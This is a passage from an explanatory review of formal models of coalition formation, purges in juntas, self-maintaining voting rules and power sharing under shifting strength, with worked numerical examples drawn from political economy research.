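These predictions also depend on the assumption that each ruler's share rises when the group's total power falls. The University of Hawaii thesis *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* finds that other ways of dividing the spoils can make rulers disagree about which coalition should form. If they split the spoils equally, for example, each would care about how many partners he has, not how strong they are.

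### A ranking instead of a purge

People who lose a power struggle often stay on in a lower post. *Coalition formation under power relations* (Piccione and Razin, 2009) models a society in which everyone belongs to some coalition and nobody is removed. Members of a stronger coalition rank above members of a weaker one, and within a coalition the stronger person ranks higher. Each person wants only to rank as high as possible.

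Piccione and Razin call an arrangement stable if every group that could break away and improve the rank of all its members would provoke a successful counter-coalition that leaves some of them worse off than before. They then look for arrangements that remain stable under any rule for combining individuals' strengths into a coalition's strength, as long as the order of individuals by strength stays the same. This is a much stronger requirement than robustness to small changes.

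If seven people are numbered from 1, the strongest, to 7, the weakest, the top coalition consists of 1, 3, 5 and 7. The second consists of 2 and 6, and person 4 is alone at the bottom. Each coalition takes every other person from those who remain. The only leeway is that the weakest person may join a higher coalition.

This arrangement survives because the top coalition can defeat everyone below it even if they unite, since person 1 is stronger than person 2, 3 is stronger than 4, and 5 is stronger than 6. Nobody in the top coalition would gain by joining such a challenge either. Person 3, for example, would still rank second, behind person 2 instead of person 1. Person 2, the second-strongest person in society, ends up outside the top coalition because inside it he would rank below person 1 and could do better by leading the rest against it.

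As in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, people sometimes leave a rival in place because they fear the next move. Suppose all seven people are almost equally strong, so that the larger of two coalitions always wins. Persons 3, 5 and 7 would each move up if they dropped person 1. But person 1 could then join 2, 4 and 6, and those four would push 3, 5 and 7 to the bottom.

In this case the threat comes from people outside the plot, whereas General A refused to join B because B would have turned on him. Piccione and Razin rule out that danger at the next step, because members of a breakaway group cannot take part in the immediate response to it. In the 2008 model the victim cannot retaliate, so the danger comes from a conspirator's own partners. Both dangers probably exist in a dictatorship that demotes its losers.

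In both models, strength can be a disadvantage. Piccione and Razin prove that when people's powers are almost equal, the top coalition of a stable arrangement cannot include all three of the strongest people. They also find that a stable ranking can match the order of individual strength only if the strongest person can defeat everyone else combined. In the 2008 model with majority rule, the strongest person rules alone under that same condition.

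The models differ on who is indispensable. If person 1 disappears, 2, 4 and 6 form the new top coalition, while 3, 5 and 7 drop down and split up. If person 7 disappears, nobody else's coalition changes. In the 2008 model with majority rule, by contrast, losing even the weakest ruler destroys a stable group.

### Rules that survive a vote on themselves

A ruling group might also vote to change how it makes decisions, which could shift power without a purge. In *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, Gafni (2025, revised 2026) works out which voting rules are self-maintaining, meaning that no proposal to replace the rule would pass under the rule itself. In the model, each voter wants future decisions to go his way as often as possible.

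The answer depends on what voters expect to decide in future. In one version, Gafni requires a rule to survive whatever belief about future decisions the voters share, and assumes that indifferent voters support the existing rule. Among rules under which extra support never defeats a motion and unanimous votes always prevail, only three kinds then survive:

- a dictatorship
- a majority vote among three people
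- a quasi-dictatorship, in which one person has a veto but needs the agreement of at least one partner from a fixed set.

The three-person rule lasts because any two members who agree already get their way. A new rule could help one of them only at the other's expense, so no two members would both vote for it. Rules that require more people to agree are vulnerable to being voted out. Suppose motions need the consent of all three members, and everyone expects a series of motions that two favor and one opposes, with each member equally likely to be the opponent. Every motion fails, so each member gets his way a third of the time. Under a majority vote he would get it two-thirds of the time, so all three would vote for the change.

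Gafni finds that only dictatorship survives under stricter conditions, in which each voter is equally likely to favor or oppose any motion, independently of the others, and indifferent voters may vote for a change.

A group of three is stable in both models, but for different reasons. Gafni's trio lasts because no pair can improve on it, while in the 2008 model a pair would gain from expelling the third member and refrains only out of fear. Gafni's voters normally look one step ahead. When he lets them consider later changes too, more rules survive. With four voters and evenly divided opinions, the number of surviving weighted-majority rules rises from 30 to 40 out of 80.

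An extension of Gafni's model is closer to a struggle over spoils. A ruling committee with equal votes shares a fixed prize equally, and a majority can shrink the committee. If members care only about the prize and look just one step ahead, only committees of one or two last. Applying the 2008 procedure to players of exactly equal power gives stable sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Three members of a committee of four could expel the fourth, but farsighted members would see that two of the three could then expel the third, so the committee lasts.

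In the extension, larger committees also make better decisions, which benefits everyone. Gafni finds that a committee of 217 can last if each member judges correctly 60% of the time and the spoils account for 60% of the payoff. A dictatorship and a small oligarchy can also last under these conditions, and the starting size affects which of the three emerges. The 2008 model, which leaves out this benefit, allows large committees of near equals only at particular sizes.

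## Can a coalition of two last?

Under majority rule, a ruling coalition of two can never last if its members differ in power, and two is the only size for which this is true. Either member would be self-enforcing alone, so the pair lasts only if neither holds more than half of their combined power. But the stronger member always holds more than half.

The stronger partner also gains by eliminating the weaker one. With powers of 51 and 49, proportional sharing gives him 51% of the spoils while the pair lasts and 100% once he rules alone. Making the first proposal doesn't save the weaker partner. If he proposes that both stay, he needs the stronger partner's vote, and the stronger partner does better by refusing and proposing to rule alone when his turn comes.

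### Exact ties

The pair survives if the partners have exactly equal power. Egorov and Sonin still call every pair unstable, because they count a group with a tie as stable only if it would stay stable after almost any small change in its members' powers. Nearly every such change would give one of two equal partners a majority.

In another of Egorov and Sonin's examples, a club of oligarchs draws lots for office, and a majority of the club can expel the other members. In a club of two, neither member has a majority, so neither can expel the other. But either of them could still take the contest to the public. In open elections, the candidates outbid one another with promises of patronage until the winner has promised away all the material gains of office and keeps only the satisfaction of holding it. Two oligarchs avoid open elections if the material gains are worth more than that satisfaction.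 Four oligarchs avoid them only if the gains are worth more than three times that satisfaction, so in this respect a pair holds together more easily than a larger club. The example assumes that both oligarchs respect the equal votes. If they settled their disputes by force, they would not be exactly equal, and the stronger one could remove the other.

Jordan (2003), in *Majority rule with dollar voting*, finds the same exception in a model where wealth is the only source of power and any coalition with more than half of the wealth can take the rest. Some coalition can profit from an attack unless one person owns everything or two people own exactly half each. Jordan also applies a weaker test, which counts an attack only if it leads to another distribution that passes the test. More distributions pass this test, including any in which one person owns exactly half of the wealth. The others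 cannot outvote this person. He could help one of them rob another, but any gain would give him more than half, and he could then rob his accomplice.

### When a purge needs more than a majority

For any winning threshold α, the stronger partner can eliminate the weaker one if s > α(s + w). The pair is therefore self-enforcing exactly when his share of its power, s/(s + w), is at most α. Rearranging gives a limit on how unequal the partners can be:

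s/w ≤ α/(1 − α).

| Winning threshold α | Largest ratio of powers at which a pair lasts | Smallest share of the pair's power that protects the weaker partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 2/3 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10% |

At a threshold of one half, a pair lasts only if the partners are equally strong. At 51%, it lasts if the stronger partner is no more than about 4% stronger. The allowed gap grows gradually with the threshold, and majority rule is the extreme case. When the threshold α is only slightly above one half, nearly all pairs still break up, and those that last are nearly equal in strength.

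Raising the threshold can only help a pair. If two partners are safe from each other at 60%, they are also safe at 75%. A higher threshold can hurt a larger group, because it can also make a breakaway pair inside the group safe.

### Why the pair never forms

The proof begins with two people already in power. In a society of three, two would first have to agree to remove the third. If generals A, B and C have powers 3, 4 and 5, no two of them would agree to this under majority rule, because the stronger would then remove the weaker.

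The model therefore predicts that the pair never forms. Two-man juntas would also be rare if pairs formed and quickly broke up, but then historians would find many double purges, in which two conspirators removed a third and one of them then removed the other. The model predicts no such purges, because the weaker man refuses at the start. This prediction depends on his foresight, since a myopic general would accept the offer.

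Two people can still end up in power together without choosing to, for example when a third member of their coalition dies. If C dies, B eliminates A, and if A dies, C eliminates B. In both cases, the person eliminated was safe while the third member was alive.

The weaker man has reason to fear his partner's strength even though it would help them win. Egorov and Sonin cite a related argument by Guriev and Sonin (2009) about oligarchs whose competition destroys wealth. The oligarchs would benefit from a leader strong enough to restrain them all, but they more often choose a weak dictator because a strong one might take their property.

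### How a stricter threshold can shrink the ruling group

A stricter threshold makes every purge harder, but it can also lead to a purge that a looser one would have prevented. Suppose α lies between 4/7 and 7/12 (roughly 57.1% to 58.3%). A and B together hold 7 of the 12 units, just enough to eliminate C. With C gone, B holds 4 of the remaining 7 units, which is not enough to eliminate A. A can therefore safely join B in eliminating C, even though C is the strongest of the three.

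Applying the 2008 procedure at every threshold gives the following results for the same three generals. Each range includes its lower end but not its upper end.

| Winning threshold | Pairs that could take power and last | Final rulers |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 to 5/9 (50% to 55.6%) | None | A, B and C |
| 5/9 to 4/7 (55.6% to 57.1%) | B and C | B and C |
| 4/7 to 7/12 (57.1% to 58.3%) | A and B, B and C | A and B |
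| 7/12 to 5/8 (58.3% to 62.5%) | B and C | B and C |
| 5/8 to 2/3 (62.5% to 66.7%) | A and C, B and C | A and C |
| 2/3 to 3/4 (66.7% to 75%) | B and C | B and C |
| 3/4 and above | None | A, B and C |

Each of the three generals loses his place at some value of the threshold. When two pairs could last, the pair with less total power takes over. All three stay only when the threshold is low enough that the members of every pair fear each other, or so high that no pair can remove the third general.

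The paradox arises because the same threshold applies to the purge that would remove the third general and to the one that might follow it. As α rises from one half, the second purge becomes impossible before the first does. The two partners are then safe from each other, so distrust no longer stops them from removing the third general.

For a pair with powers s and w in a society with total power T, there is some threshold at which the pair can both win and last if

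s/(s + w) < (s + w)/T, or equivalently (s + w)² > s × T.

For A and B, the two sides of the last inequality are 49 and 48, which is why their range is so narrow. For B and C, they are 81 and 60. Some pairs have no such range. If the three powers were 1, 4 and 5, the two sides for the weakest and strongest generals would be 36 and 50, so the inequality would fail. Any threshold high enough to protect the weakest general from his partner would also prevent the two of them from removing the third.

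A and B would also rule under majority rule if they could form a binding party, as in the earlier extension by Acemoglu and colleagues. A threshold between 57.1% and 58.3% has the same effect as a binding party. B still cannot credibly promise to spare A, but he does not need to, because he lacks the power to remove A.

### What the threshold could stand for

In a committee that obeys its own rules, α is the majority needed to expel a member. Where force decides the outcome, α can represent the defender's advantage. For example, a general in a fortified headquarters may survive an attack by somewhat larger forces because he only has to hold out.

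Secrecy can also raise the threshold. Suppose plotters can brief only two-thirds of their troops without giving the plan away, while the victim can call on all of his. The plotters then need more than one and a half times the victim's power, a threshold of 60%. A pair would last if its stronger member were no more than one and a half times as strong as the weaker.

But surprise may help the attacker instead. If the plotters can use all their troops and the victim only two-thirds of his, the plotters need only 40% of the total power, a lower threshold than the theory allows. If two partners held 55% and 45% of the power, whoever struck first would win. Equal partners would also be in danger, so the exception for ties would disappear.

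The model also applies the same α to every purge, which matters for pairs. Suppose a simple majority is enough to remove C, who suspects nothing, but B would need more than 60% to remove A, who has just seen how a purge works. A and B would then eliminate C and stay together, because they hold 58% of the three generals' power, enough to remove C, while B holds only 57% of the pair's power, too little to remove A. If the two thresholds were reversed, no pair could last and all three generals would stay. Predicting whether a pair will form therefore requires knowing both how hard it is to remove the third man now and how hard it would be for one partner to remove the other later.

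### When a purge is expensive

In a purge, the stronger partner gains exactly the weaker partner's share. If the weaker one has 2% of the pair's power, eliminating him raises the stronger one's share of the spoils from 98% to 100%. The stronger one could easily lose more than that through fighting in the capital or a split in the army. The 2008 model excludes this possibility by assuming that a purge causes only a very small loss, ε. For this pair, ε would have to be below 1% of the spoils, so the stronger partner would always gain from the purge.

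This extension of the model to larger costs is not a result of the 2008 article. Let c be the cost of a purge to each survivor, as a share of the total spoils. The stronger partner now eliminates the weaker one only if he has the power to and the weaker one's share is greater than c. The weaker partner is therefore in danger when his share is between c and 1 − α. With a threshold of 60% and a cost of 10%, that range is 10% to 40%.

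| Weaker partner's share of power | Can the stronger partner remove him? | Net gain from removing him | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | −5% | He stays |
| 20% | Yes | 10% | He loses his place |
| 35% | Yes | 25% | He loses his place |
| 45% | No | None | He stays |

A partner can thus be safe either because he is too strong to remove or because he has too little power to be worth taking. A partner who grew from 5% to 20% of the pair's power would no longer be safe. If c is at least 1 − α, there is no danger zone and every pair lasts. With a threshold of 90%, for example, a c of 10% is enough.

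The risk of failure deters a purge just as a cost does. Suppose a purge fails one time in ten, and the stronger partner then loses everything. A purge would give him an average share of 90%, which he already has for certain if his partner holds 10%. If he cares only about his average share, he gains nothing by attacking a partner who holds 10% or less.

The cost of a purge protects the weaker partner, but it also limits how much he can receive. If the stronger partner promised him half of the spoils, a purge would gain the stronger partner that half, and a cost of 10% would no longer prevent it. A partner who is weak enough to remove can rely on a promise only up to the value of c.

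High purge costs are better at preserving an existing pair than at creating one from a trio. Suppose that in the earlier example of generals A, B and C under majority rule, every purge costs each survivor the same amount. After C's removal A would have 43% of the spoils, so B would spare him only if a purge cost at least 43%. But A would have to bear the same cost to help remove C, which would leave him with nothing. This holds for any trio in which only the cost protects the weaker partner, because a cost high enough to protect him uses up everything he would get from the pair.

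The pair can form if the later purge would hurt those who carry it out more than the earlier one. A and B might be able to arrest C quickly because they outnumber him, while a fight between A and B would be long and destructive. If A and B each lost 5% of the spoils by removing C, and B would then lose 45% by removing A, A would end up with 38% instead of the 25% he has in the trio. B would gain 43% by eliminating A, which is less than he would lose, so the two would go on ruling together.

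## Does it matter how far ahead the members look?

General A turns down B's offer because he foresees that B would remove him next. In the 2008 model, the players receive the spoils only once, after the last purge, so A gains nothing from holding power with B before then. Real ministers collect income and privileges for as long as they hold office, so someone in A's position might prefer a few good years with B to a smaller share for life.

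### Payoffs in every period

*Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) allows for this by letting the game go on forever and giving the rulers a payoff in every period. Within a period, members of the ruling coalition propose and vote much as in the earlier 2008 game, under majority rule. If no proposal passes, the same people rule for another period.

How much a player cares about the future depends on the discount factor, β, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff in the next period counts β times as much as the same payoff now, a payoff two periods away counts β² times as much, and so on. A player's total payoff is

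(1 − β) × the discounted sum of his shares of the spoils, minus ε, also discounted, for each change of rulers.

As before, the rulers share the spoils in proportion to their power, and the cost ε is very small. Multiplying the sum by 1 − β turns it into a weighted average, so a general who keeps 25% of the spoils forever has a payoff of 25%.

In this version the rulers may bring back someone they removed earlier. This barely helps A, because only the current rulers vote, and once B rules alone he has no reason to invite anyone back. Acemoglu and colleagues also solve the game with permanent elimination, and the outcomes in their examples are the same.

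They consider only Markov strategies, in which players respond to who is in power now and not to how those people got there. Under that restriction, they prove that if β is high enough, the junta moves in a single step, in the first period, to the coalition that the recursive procedure selects. That coalition often has several members, and it rules forever. They also prove that if β is close to zero, the junta always ends in the rule of one person, as Tullock conjectured.

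### How an impatient junta shrinks

Suppose the three generals again have powers 3, 4 and 5, and β is close to zero. A and B both want to rule as a pair because it would raise their shares at once. Whichever proposes it first gets the other's vote, and they remove C. In the next period, B proposes to rule alone, and his 4 of the remaining 7 units of power are enough to pass it.

C cannot prevent this by making the first proposal. If C offered to rule with A, A would get 38% of the spoils in the next period. But A expects B to propose a pair later in the current period, which would give A 43%, so A votes no. A therefore still calculates as carefully as before within the current period and is shortsighted only about later ones.

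The same thing happens in any group of two or more. The weakest member never has more than half of the power, so the others can always remove someone, and each of them gets a larger share as soon as they do. If nobody looks beyond that immediate gain, the purges stop only when one person is left.

Tullock also concluded that juntas tend toward one-man rule, but he proposed a different mechanism. He thought that one member would gather power and try to rule alone. If he succeeded, the junta would end. If he failed, the others would expel him, and the process would start again with one fewer member. In the game, impatience is enough to produce one-man rule, even though nobody gathers power and no plot fails. The game doesn't test whether Tullock's mechanism would produce one-man rule among patient members.

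### How much patience is enough?

Acemoglu and colleagues do not say how high β must be, but we can work it out for three generals if we ignore ε. If A joins B against C, he gets 3/7 of the spoils for one period and then nothing, which is worth (1 − β) × 3/7. If he refuses, he keeps 1/4 forever. He therefore joins only if β is below 5/12, or about 0.42.

| Plot | Weaker partner | His share now | His share in the pair | He joins if β is below |
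|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B against C | A | 25% | 43% | 0.42 |
| A and C against B | A | 25% | 38% | 0.33 |
| B and C against A | B | 33% | 44% | 0.25 |

In each row the cutoff equals the victim's share of the trio's power. If w is the weaker partner's power, P the pair's total and T the trio's, the weaker partner joins when (1 − β) × w/P > w/T. This simplifies to β < 1 − P/T, where the right-hand side is the victim's share. Removing a stronger colleague frees more of the spoils, so it tempts the weaker partner more. C, the strongest of the three, is therefore the first in danger when his colleagues become less patient.

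A discount factor of 0.42 would be very low for a period of a month or a year, but a period here is the time B needs to get rid of A, which might be longer. Suppose A discounts the future by 10% a year. He would then join the plot if he expected to share power with B for more than eight years. He might also discount the future because he is ill, or because the regime could fall to a foreign army at any time. If he thinks he has only a 60% chance of surviving each year, whatever he does, the prospect of two years with B is enough for him to join.

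A junta can become less stable even if its members' powers don't change, because an old general, or one who expects the regime to collapse soon, has less to lose from a partner who will betray him later.

### The wish to be weak

In another of the article's examples, A, B and C still have powers of 3, 4 and 5, but the fourth general, D, has 7.5. If the generals are patient, A, B and C remove him, just as they removed the D with power 10. Acemoglu and colleagues write that no winning coalition that includes D is stable, but this isn't quite right, because A and C together have 8 units, enough to hold D in check, and B and C have 9. A, B and C still take over, because they have less total power than either A, C and D or B, C and D.

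Now suppose that before the game begins D can raise or lower his power by up to 4 units. Raising it does not help, because even at 11.5 he has less than the other three combined, and they still remove him. But if he cuts his power to between 4 and 5, he becomes a weaker partner than C, so A, B and D form the ruling coalition and remove C. At 4.9, for example, D would get 41% of the spoils instead of nothing.

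Acemoglu and colleagues use the example to argue against Tullock's suggestion that members of a junta will build up their strength for the coming fight, but they add that members will not always want to be weak. The example depends on D being able to add no more than 4 units. If he could add 5, he would have 12.5, more than the others combined, and would rule alone. Only D has a choice in the example. If C could respond, he would want to cut his own power to just below D's, and D would then want to cut his in turn.

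Patience also affects D, the strongest general, who loses everything when his colleagues are patient but wins everything when all four generals care only about the next period. In the second case, A would rather rule with D than with B and C, because A and D together have only 10.5 units, so A's share would be 29% instead of 25%. A and D have a majority of the 19.5 units, so they remove B and C, and D then removes A.

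### When those outside keep their votes

The same article compares juntas with democracies by changing a single rule. In a junta, a member who loses his place also loses his vote. In a legislature, parties outside the government still vote, so a proposal always needs more than half of the original players' total power.

Under the democratic rule, the players move at once to the minimal winning coalition, as they did when parties were binding, and it stays in office. With powers 3, 4 and 5, that coalition is A and B. B would still like to rule alone, but he now needs more than 6 of the original 12 units of power. He has only 4, and A and C both vote against him. A can therefore join B safely without a contract.

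The table compares the outcomes for four sets of powers. The second column shows the purges in a junta whose members look only at the next period.

| Powers of A, B, C and D | Impatient junta | Patient junta | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 (no D) | A and B, then B | A, B and C | A and B |
| 3, 4, 5, 7.5 | A and D, then D | A, B and C | A and D |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | A, B and C, then A and B, then B | A, B and C | A, B and C |
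| 2, 4, 7, 10 | A and D, then D | B, C and D | A and D |

An impatient junta first forms the minimal winning coalition, which is also the final coalition in a democracy. The democracy stops there because the people it left out can still block the next step. Patience makes little difference in a democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this coalition forms when members are patient (high β) and when they are impatient (low β), although their result does not cover the values in between.

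They also show that the rulers of a patient junta never have less combined power than the rulers of a democracy with the same players. In that sense, dictatorships are paradoxically more inclusive. They warn against overinterpreting this result, because a dictatorship often starts with a much smaller set of people who could rule. The junta also doesn't always include everyone who would govern in the democracy. In the second row of the table, D governs in the democracy but not in the junta.

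C's vote gives A rather weak protection. C is out of office whether A stays or goes, and he votes against B only because he loses ε whenever the rulers change. Any small favor from B would outweigh that loss, but the model excludes such favors by fixing everyone's share in advance. In a real parliament, C might have a better reason to protect A, such as the hope of governing with him later, or he might help bring down the government out of resentment.

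### Can threats about the future hold a coalition together?

Under Markov strategies, members of a junta cannot deter purges by agreeing to turn on whoever starts one, because that would require them to respond to how the current rulers came to power. If they could respond to the past, perhaps they could sustain coalitions that the junta article rules out.

In *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, Ali and Liu (2026) study what such threats can achieve when the same players face the same decision in every period. A plan specifies what everyone does after every possible history. A coalition that can depart from the plan will do so if all its members gain, taking into account what happens to them afterwards under the plan. A plan is a perfect coalitional equilibrium if no coalition ever wants to depart from it, even after an earlier departure.

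Their first example has three people, Ann, Bella and Carol, and a room for two. Each would rather share than live alone, but each has a different favorite roommate.

| | With Ann | With Bella | With Carol | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's payoff | – | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bella's payoff | 2 | – | 3 | 1 |
| Carol's payoff | 3 | 2 | – | 1 |

If they choose only once, no pair is stable. If Ann and Bella share, for example, Bella and Carol would both prefer to share with each other. If they choose again every month, Ann and Bella can stay together under a plan that leaves Bella on her own from the next month if she defects to Carol. Defecting would give Bella 3 for one month and 1 every month afterwards, instead of 2 every month, so she does not gain by defecting if her discount factor is at least one half.

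The general method is to name a scapegoat in every coalition that might break the agreement. The other players punish him as if he had acted alone, and his accomplices go free. Deterring one member is enough, because a plot needs the consent of all of them. Ali and Liu prove that if no two players have exactly the same interests, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible division that gives each of them more than the others could hold him to if he acted alone. The result also holds if plotters have to worry about further plots among themselves.

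Threats to punish everybody equally work much less well, because after a breach of the agreement all the players would want to call off the punishment. A junta whose members threatened one another with a civil war that would ruin them all would have this problem.

In one of their applications, which is close to a dictatorship, three players divide a dollar in every period. Player 1 can veto any change, but he needs the support of one other player to make one. If the players ignore past behavior, player 1 ends up with the whole dollar. They can still sustain an equal split by agreeing that after any breach, player 1 will take everything from then on. A player who helped player 1 break the agreement would get at most one dollar today and nothing later, so he refuses if the discount factor is at least two-thirds.

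Secret payments undo this. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and player 1 wants player 2's help to break the equal split. He gives player 2 today's dollar and secretly pays him another three. Player 2 then has four dollars today and nothing later, a discounted average of 40 cents per period. Player 1 loses three dollars today and gets a dollar in every later period, a discounted average of 60 cents. Both do better than the 33 cents they each got from the equal split.

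If player 3 could see the payment, the plan could depend on its size. After a large bribe, players 2 and 3 could leave player 1 with nothing, so he would never offer one. After a small bribe, player 1 would take everything as before, and player 2 would not accept it. When the payment is secret, player 3 knows that players 1 and 2 broke the agreement but not which of them gained, so he cannot tell whom to punish. Ali and Liu prove that if players 1 and 2 can pay each other secretly, player 3 gets nothing in any equilibrium, however patient the players are. If player 1 can also make secret deals with player 3, player 1 gets the whole dollar.

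The proof allows bribes of any size. In the example, player 1 has to pay three times a period's total revenue, which a politician without savings or credit could not do. Still, bribes are easier to hide than purges, and dictatorships rarely publish their accounts.

How much of this applies to a junta depends on whether the losers remain in the game. In Ali and Liu's games, nothing the players do today limits what they can do tomorrow, so Ann and Carol will still be there next month to shut Bella out. In a junta, if B eliminates A after the two of them have removed C, nobody is left to punish B. Threats of future punishment therefore cannot hold that pair together, and A has the same reason to refuse B's offer with or without the restriction to Markov strategies.

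The restriction could matter more where a purge leaves several people in power, since they could agree to treat whoever started it worse than the rest. It could also matter where rulers demote their rivals and may need them again. In such a regime, generals might keep to a division of the spoils that no single round of bargaining would produce, as long as they could see who was paying whom.

### From juntas to constitutions

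Foresight can also keep people from making changes that would benefit all of them, as Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin show in their 2012 article on constitutions, coalitions and clubs. In their model, a political arrangement can be a constitution, a set of voters or a club's membership, and it determines both what people receive and who can make the next change.

In one of their examples, an elite rules an absolute monarchy. The elite and the middle class would both be better off under a constitutional monarchy, but that would give the middle class enough power to introduce full democracy, which the elite likes less than absolute monarchy. A patient elite therefore keeps the absolute monarchy, while a shortsighted one would accept the change and soon end up in a democracy. Like General A, the patient elite refuses an immediate gain because the people who would share it could not promise to stop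 there.

In these models the players know in advance how power will be distributed under each arrangement. *Political Economy in a Changing World* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2013) extends the approach to settings where random shocks can change the distribution of power.

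## Can two partners share power when the balance between them can shift?

A ruler who controls appointments, budgets and the police can use them to become stronger. The 2008 model leaves this out because it fixes each player's power for the whole game. Even with power fixed, a pair of unequal partners breaks up under majority rule. With a higher threshold some pairs last, but only while the balance stays within the range that protects the weaker partner. A weaker partner who expects the stronger one to grow beyond that range may do better to fight while he still has a chance.

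### Power taken in small steps

Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009) models a dictator and the allies who keep him in office. The dictator wants to gain power at their expense, for example by putting his own men in charge of the police. No court will stop him, so the allies can punish him only by rebelling, and the rebellion may fail.

The allies also can't fully observe what the dictator is doing. When he dismisses a minister, he may be moving toward one-man rule or just getting rid of an incompetent. If the allies rebelled at every suspicious event, they would risk their lives over false alarms, but waiting for proof would let him take a great deal of power first. If they rebel only when the evidence looks bad enough, some power grabs will succeed, and they may also rebel when he has taken nothing.

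Each successful grab makes a later rebellion less likely to succeed. Suppose the allies receive 30% of the spoils. A successful rebellion would give them 90%, because the fighting destroys the rest, and a failed one would leave them with nothing. They gain from rebelling only if the chance of success is above one in three. If that chance starts at 50% and each grab lowers it by 5 points, the fourth grab takes it to 30%, and the allies can no longer protect their share by threatening to rebel. If they could see each grab clearly, they would rebel after the third.

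Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the allies can still credibly threaten to rebel, and established once they cannot. A contested dictator may fall early or may become established and rule for decades, which helps explain why dictators' tenures vary so much. Gehlbach and colleagues attribute the result to imperfect information combined with commitment problems. In *And Then There Was One!*, Svolik (2012) uses Stalin's rise to illustrate the path from contested to established dictatorship. He quotes the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, who divides supreme power in the Soviet Union into oligarchy and dictatorship, and finds dictatorship only under Stalin.

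Cheung (2024), in *Trajectories of Authoritarian Consolidation*, objects that research since Svolik has focused on whether allies rebel and neglected how rulers choose their steps. One of her examples is Mahathir Mohamad, the prime minister of Malaysia, whose party had firm rules to keep its leaders in check. From the mid-1980s he made personal appointments, changed institutional rules and set up other channels for making policy, and by the late 1990s he could depose his deputy. In data Cheung collected on 386 authoritarian leaders between 1946 and 2004, the methods a leader has already used help predict his next one, beyond what outside circumstances explain. This supports the view that rulers take power step by step, but it suggests that they depend less on luck than a model in which allies miss warning signs implies.

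### A ruler, an opposition and a physical limit

A shifting balance of power can be dangerous even without secrecy. *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo 2023) models a ruler and an opposition who both know exactly how strong the ruler is and may still end up fighting.

Here, power instead means the ruler's chance of winning a fight against the opposition, so it lies between 0 and 1. She can raise it only up to a physical limit, which depends on factors such as geography and military technology.

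1. The country produces spoils of size 1, which the ruler controls. Both sides see whether the opposition is able to fight in this period. The stronger the ruler is, the less often it is able to.
2. If the opposition is able to fight, the ruler offers it a share of the spoils, and it either accepts or fights. The winner of a fight eliminates the loser, pays a one-off cost and keeps all the spoils from then on.
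3. If the opposition is unable to fight, the ruler keeps everything. With a fixed probability, she also gets a chance to raise her power to any level up to the limit.

As in the junta article, both sides care about their discounted average payoff, and their strategies depend only on the current situation. The ruler shares nothing when the opposition cannot fight. When it can, she offers just enough to prevent a fight, unless that would take more than one period's spoils. She cannot offer more than that, and nobody would believe a promise to share more later.

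### What peace costs

Let p be the ruler's power, m the probability that the opposition is unable to fight, k the cost to the winner of a fight, and β the discount factor (Luo uses other letters). Suppose for now that p never changes. Fighting is then worth

F = (1 − p) × (1 − (1 − β)k)

to the opposition, which is its chance of winning times the value of winning. Let V be its average payoff before it knows whether it can fight. When it can, the ruler's offer leaves it exactly as well off as a fight would. When it cannot, it gets nothing now and V from the next period on. Therefore V = (1 − m)F + mβV. The opposition accepts an offer S if (1 − β)S + βV is at least F. Solving these two conditions gives the smallest acceptable offer:

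S = F / (1 − βm).

When the opposition can fight less often, it expects to wait longer for its next payment, so it demands more now.

The numbers in the rest of this example are illustrative and do not come from Luo's paper. The discount factor is 0.9, the winner of a fight loses the equivalent of three periods' spoils, and the opposition can fight with probability (1 − p)².

| Ruler's power | How often the opposition can fight | Smallest acceptable offer, as a share of the period's spoils |
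|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 76% |
| 30% | 49% | 91% |
| 40% | 36% | 99% |
| 50% | 25% | 108% |
| 70% | 9% | 116% |
| 90% | 1% | 64% |

If the ruler's power is fixed between about 41% and 81%, she cannot offer the opposition enough to keep the peace. A ruler below that range can, because the opposition expects to be able to demand another payment soon. A ruler above it can too, because the opposition would probably lose a fight. At 50% or 70%, the opposition has a reasonable chance of winning now and would wait a long time for another chance if it didn't fight.

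When the opposition expects the ruler to grow stronger, it demands more now in return for peace, because her growth will reduce what it receives later. The extra amount it demands is larger if she is aiming for more power or if chances to grab power come more often.

### A ceiling that enforces itself

The outcome depends on the physical limit. Suppose the ruler starts with a power of 10% and can raise it in 10% of the periods when the opposition cannot fight.

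| Physical limit of the ruler's power | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Up to 41% | She raises her power to the limit, and there is peace |
| 41% to 48% | They share power, and there is peace |
| 48% to 63% | They may share power in peace, or she may go to the limit and they fight |
| 63% to 81% | She raises her power to the limit, and they fight |
| Above 81% | She raises her power to the limit, and there is peace |

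Luo's main result is that the two sides can share power only if the limit on what the ruler could physically reach is neither extremely low nor extremely high. Sharing power here means that she stops at a ceiling below that limit. At either extreme, she can go all the way to the limit and still keep the peace. The opposition therefore cannot credibly threaten to fight her for doing so, and she has no reason to stop earlier.

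So a failure to share power does not always lead to war. If the limit is 90%, the ruler will eventually be almost unbeatable, and the opposition will then receive less than 1% of the spoils on average. The opposition still does not fight at the start, because the ruler has to wait about 53 periods on average for one in which the opposition cannot fight and she gets a chance to grab power. Until then, she gives the opposition 87% of the spoils whenever it can fight.

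A fight is certain when the limit is fairly high, but not high enough for her to keep the peace by sharing the spoils once she reaches it. With a limit of 70%, she could go to the limit, take everything until the opposition is next able to fight, and then fight with a 70% chance of winning. This is worth 75% of the spoils to her on average. Stopping at 41%, the highest level at which she can still give the opposition enough to prevent a fight, is worth only 65%.

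With a limit of 50%, going to the limit and fighting is worth only 50% to her, so she prefers to stop at 41% if going further would start a fight. She would even accept a ceiling of 24%. But the opposition must also be willing to fight if she breaks the agreement. If she goes past a ceiling, the opposition expects her to continue to the limit and demands extra compensation. Once her power is above about 27%, its total demand is more than she can offer, so it fights. Below 27%, she could still offer enough to prevent a fight, so a threat to punish her would be empty. Any ceiling between 27% and 41% can therefore hold.

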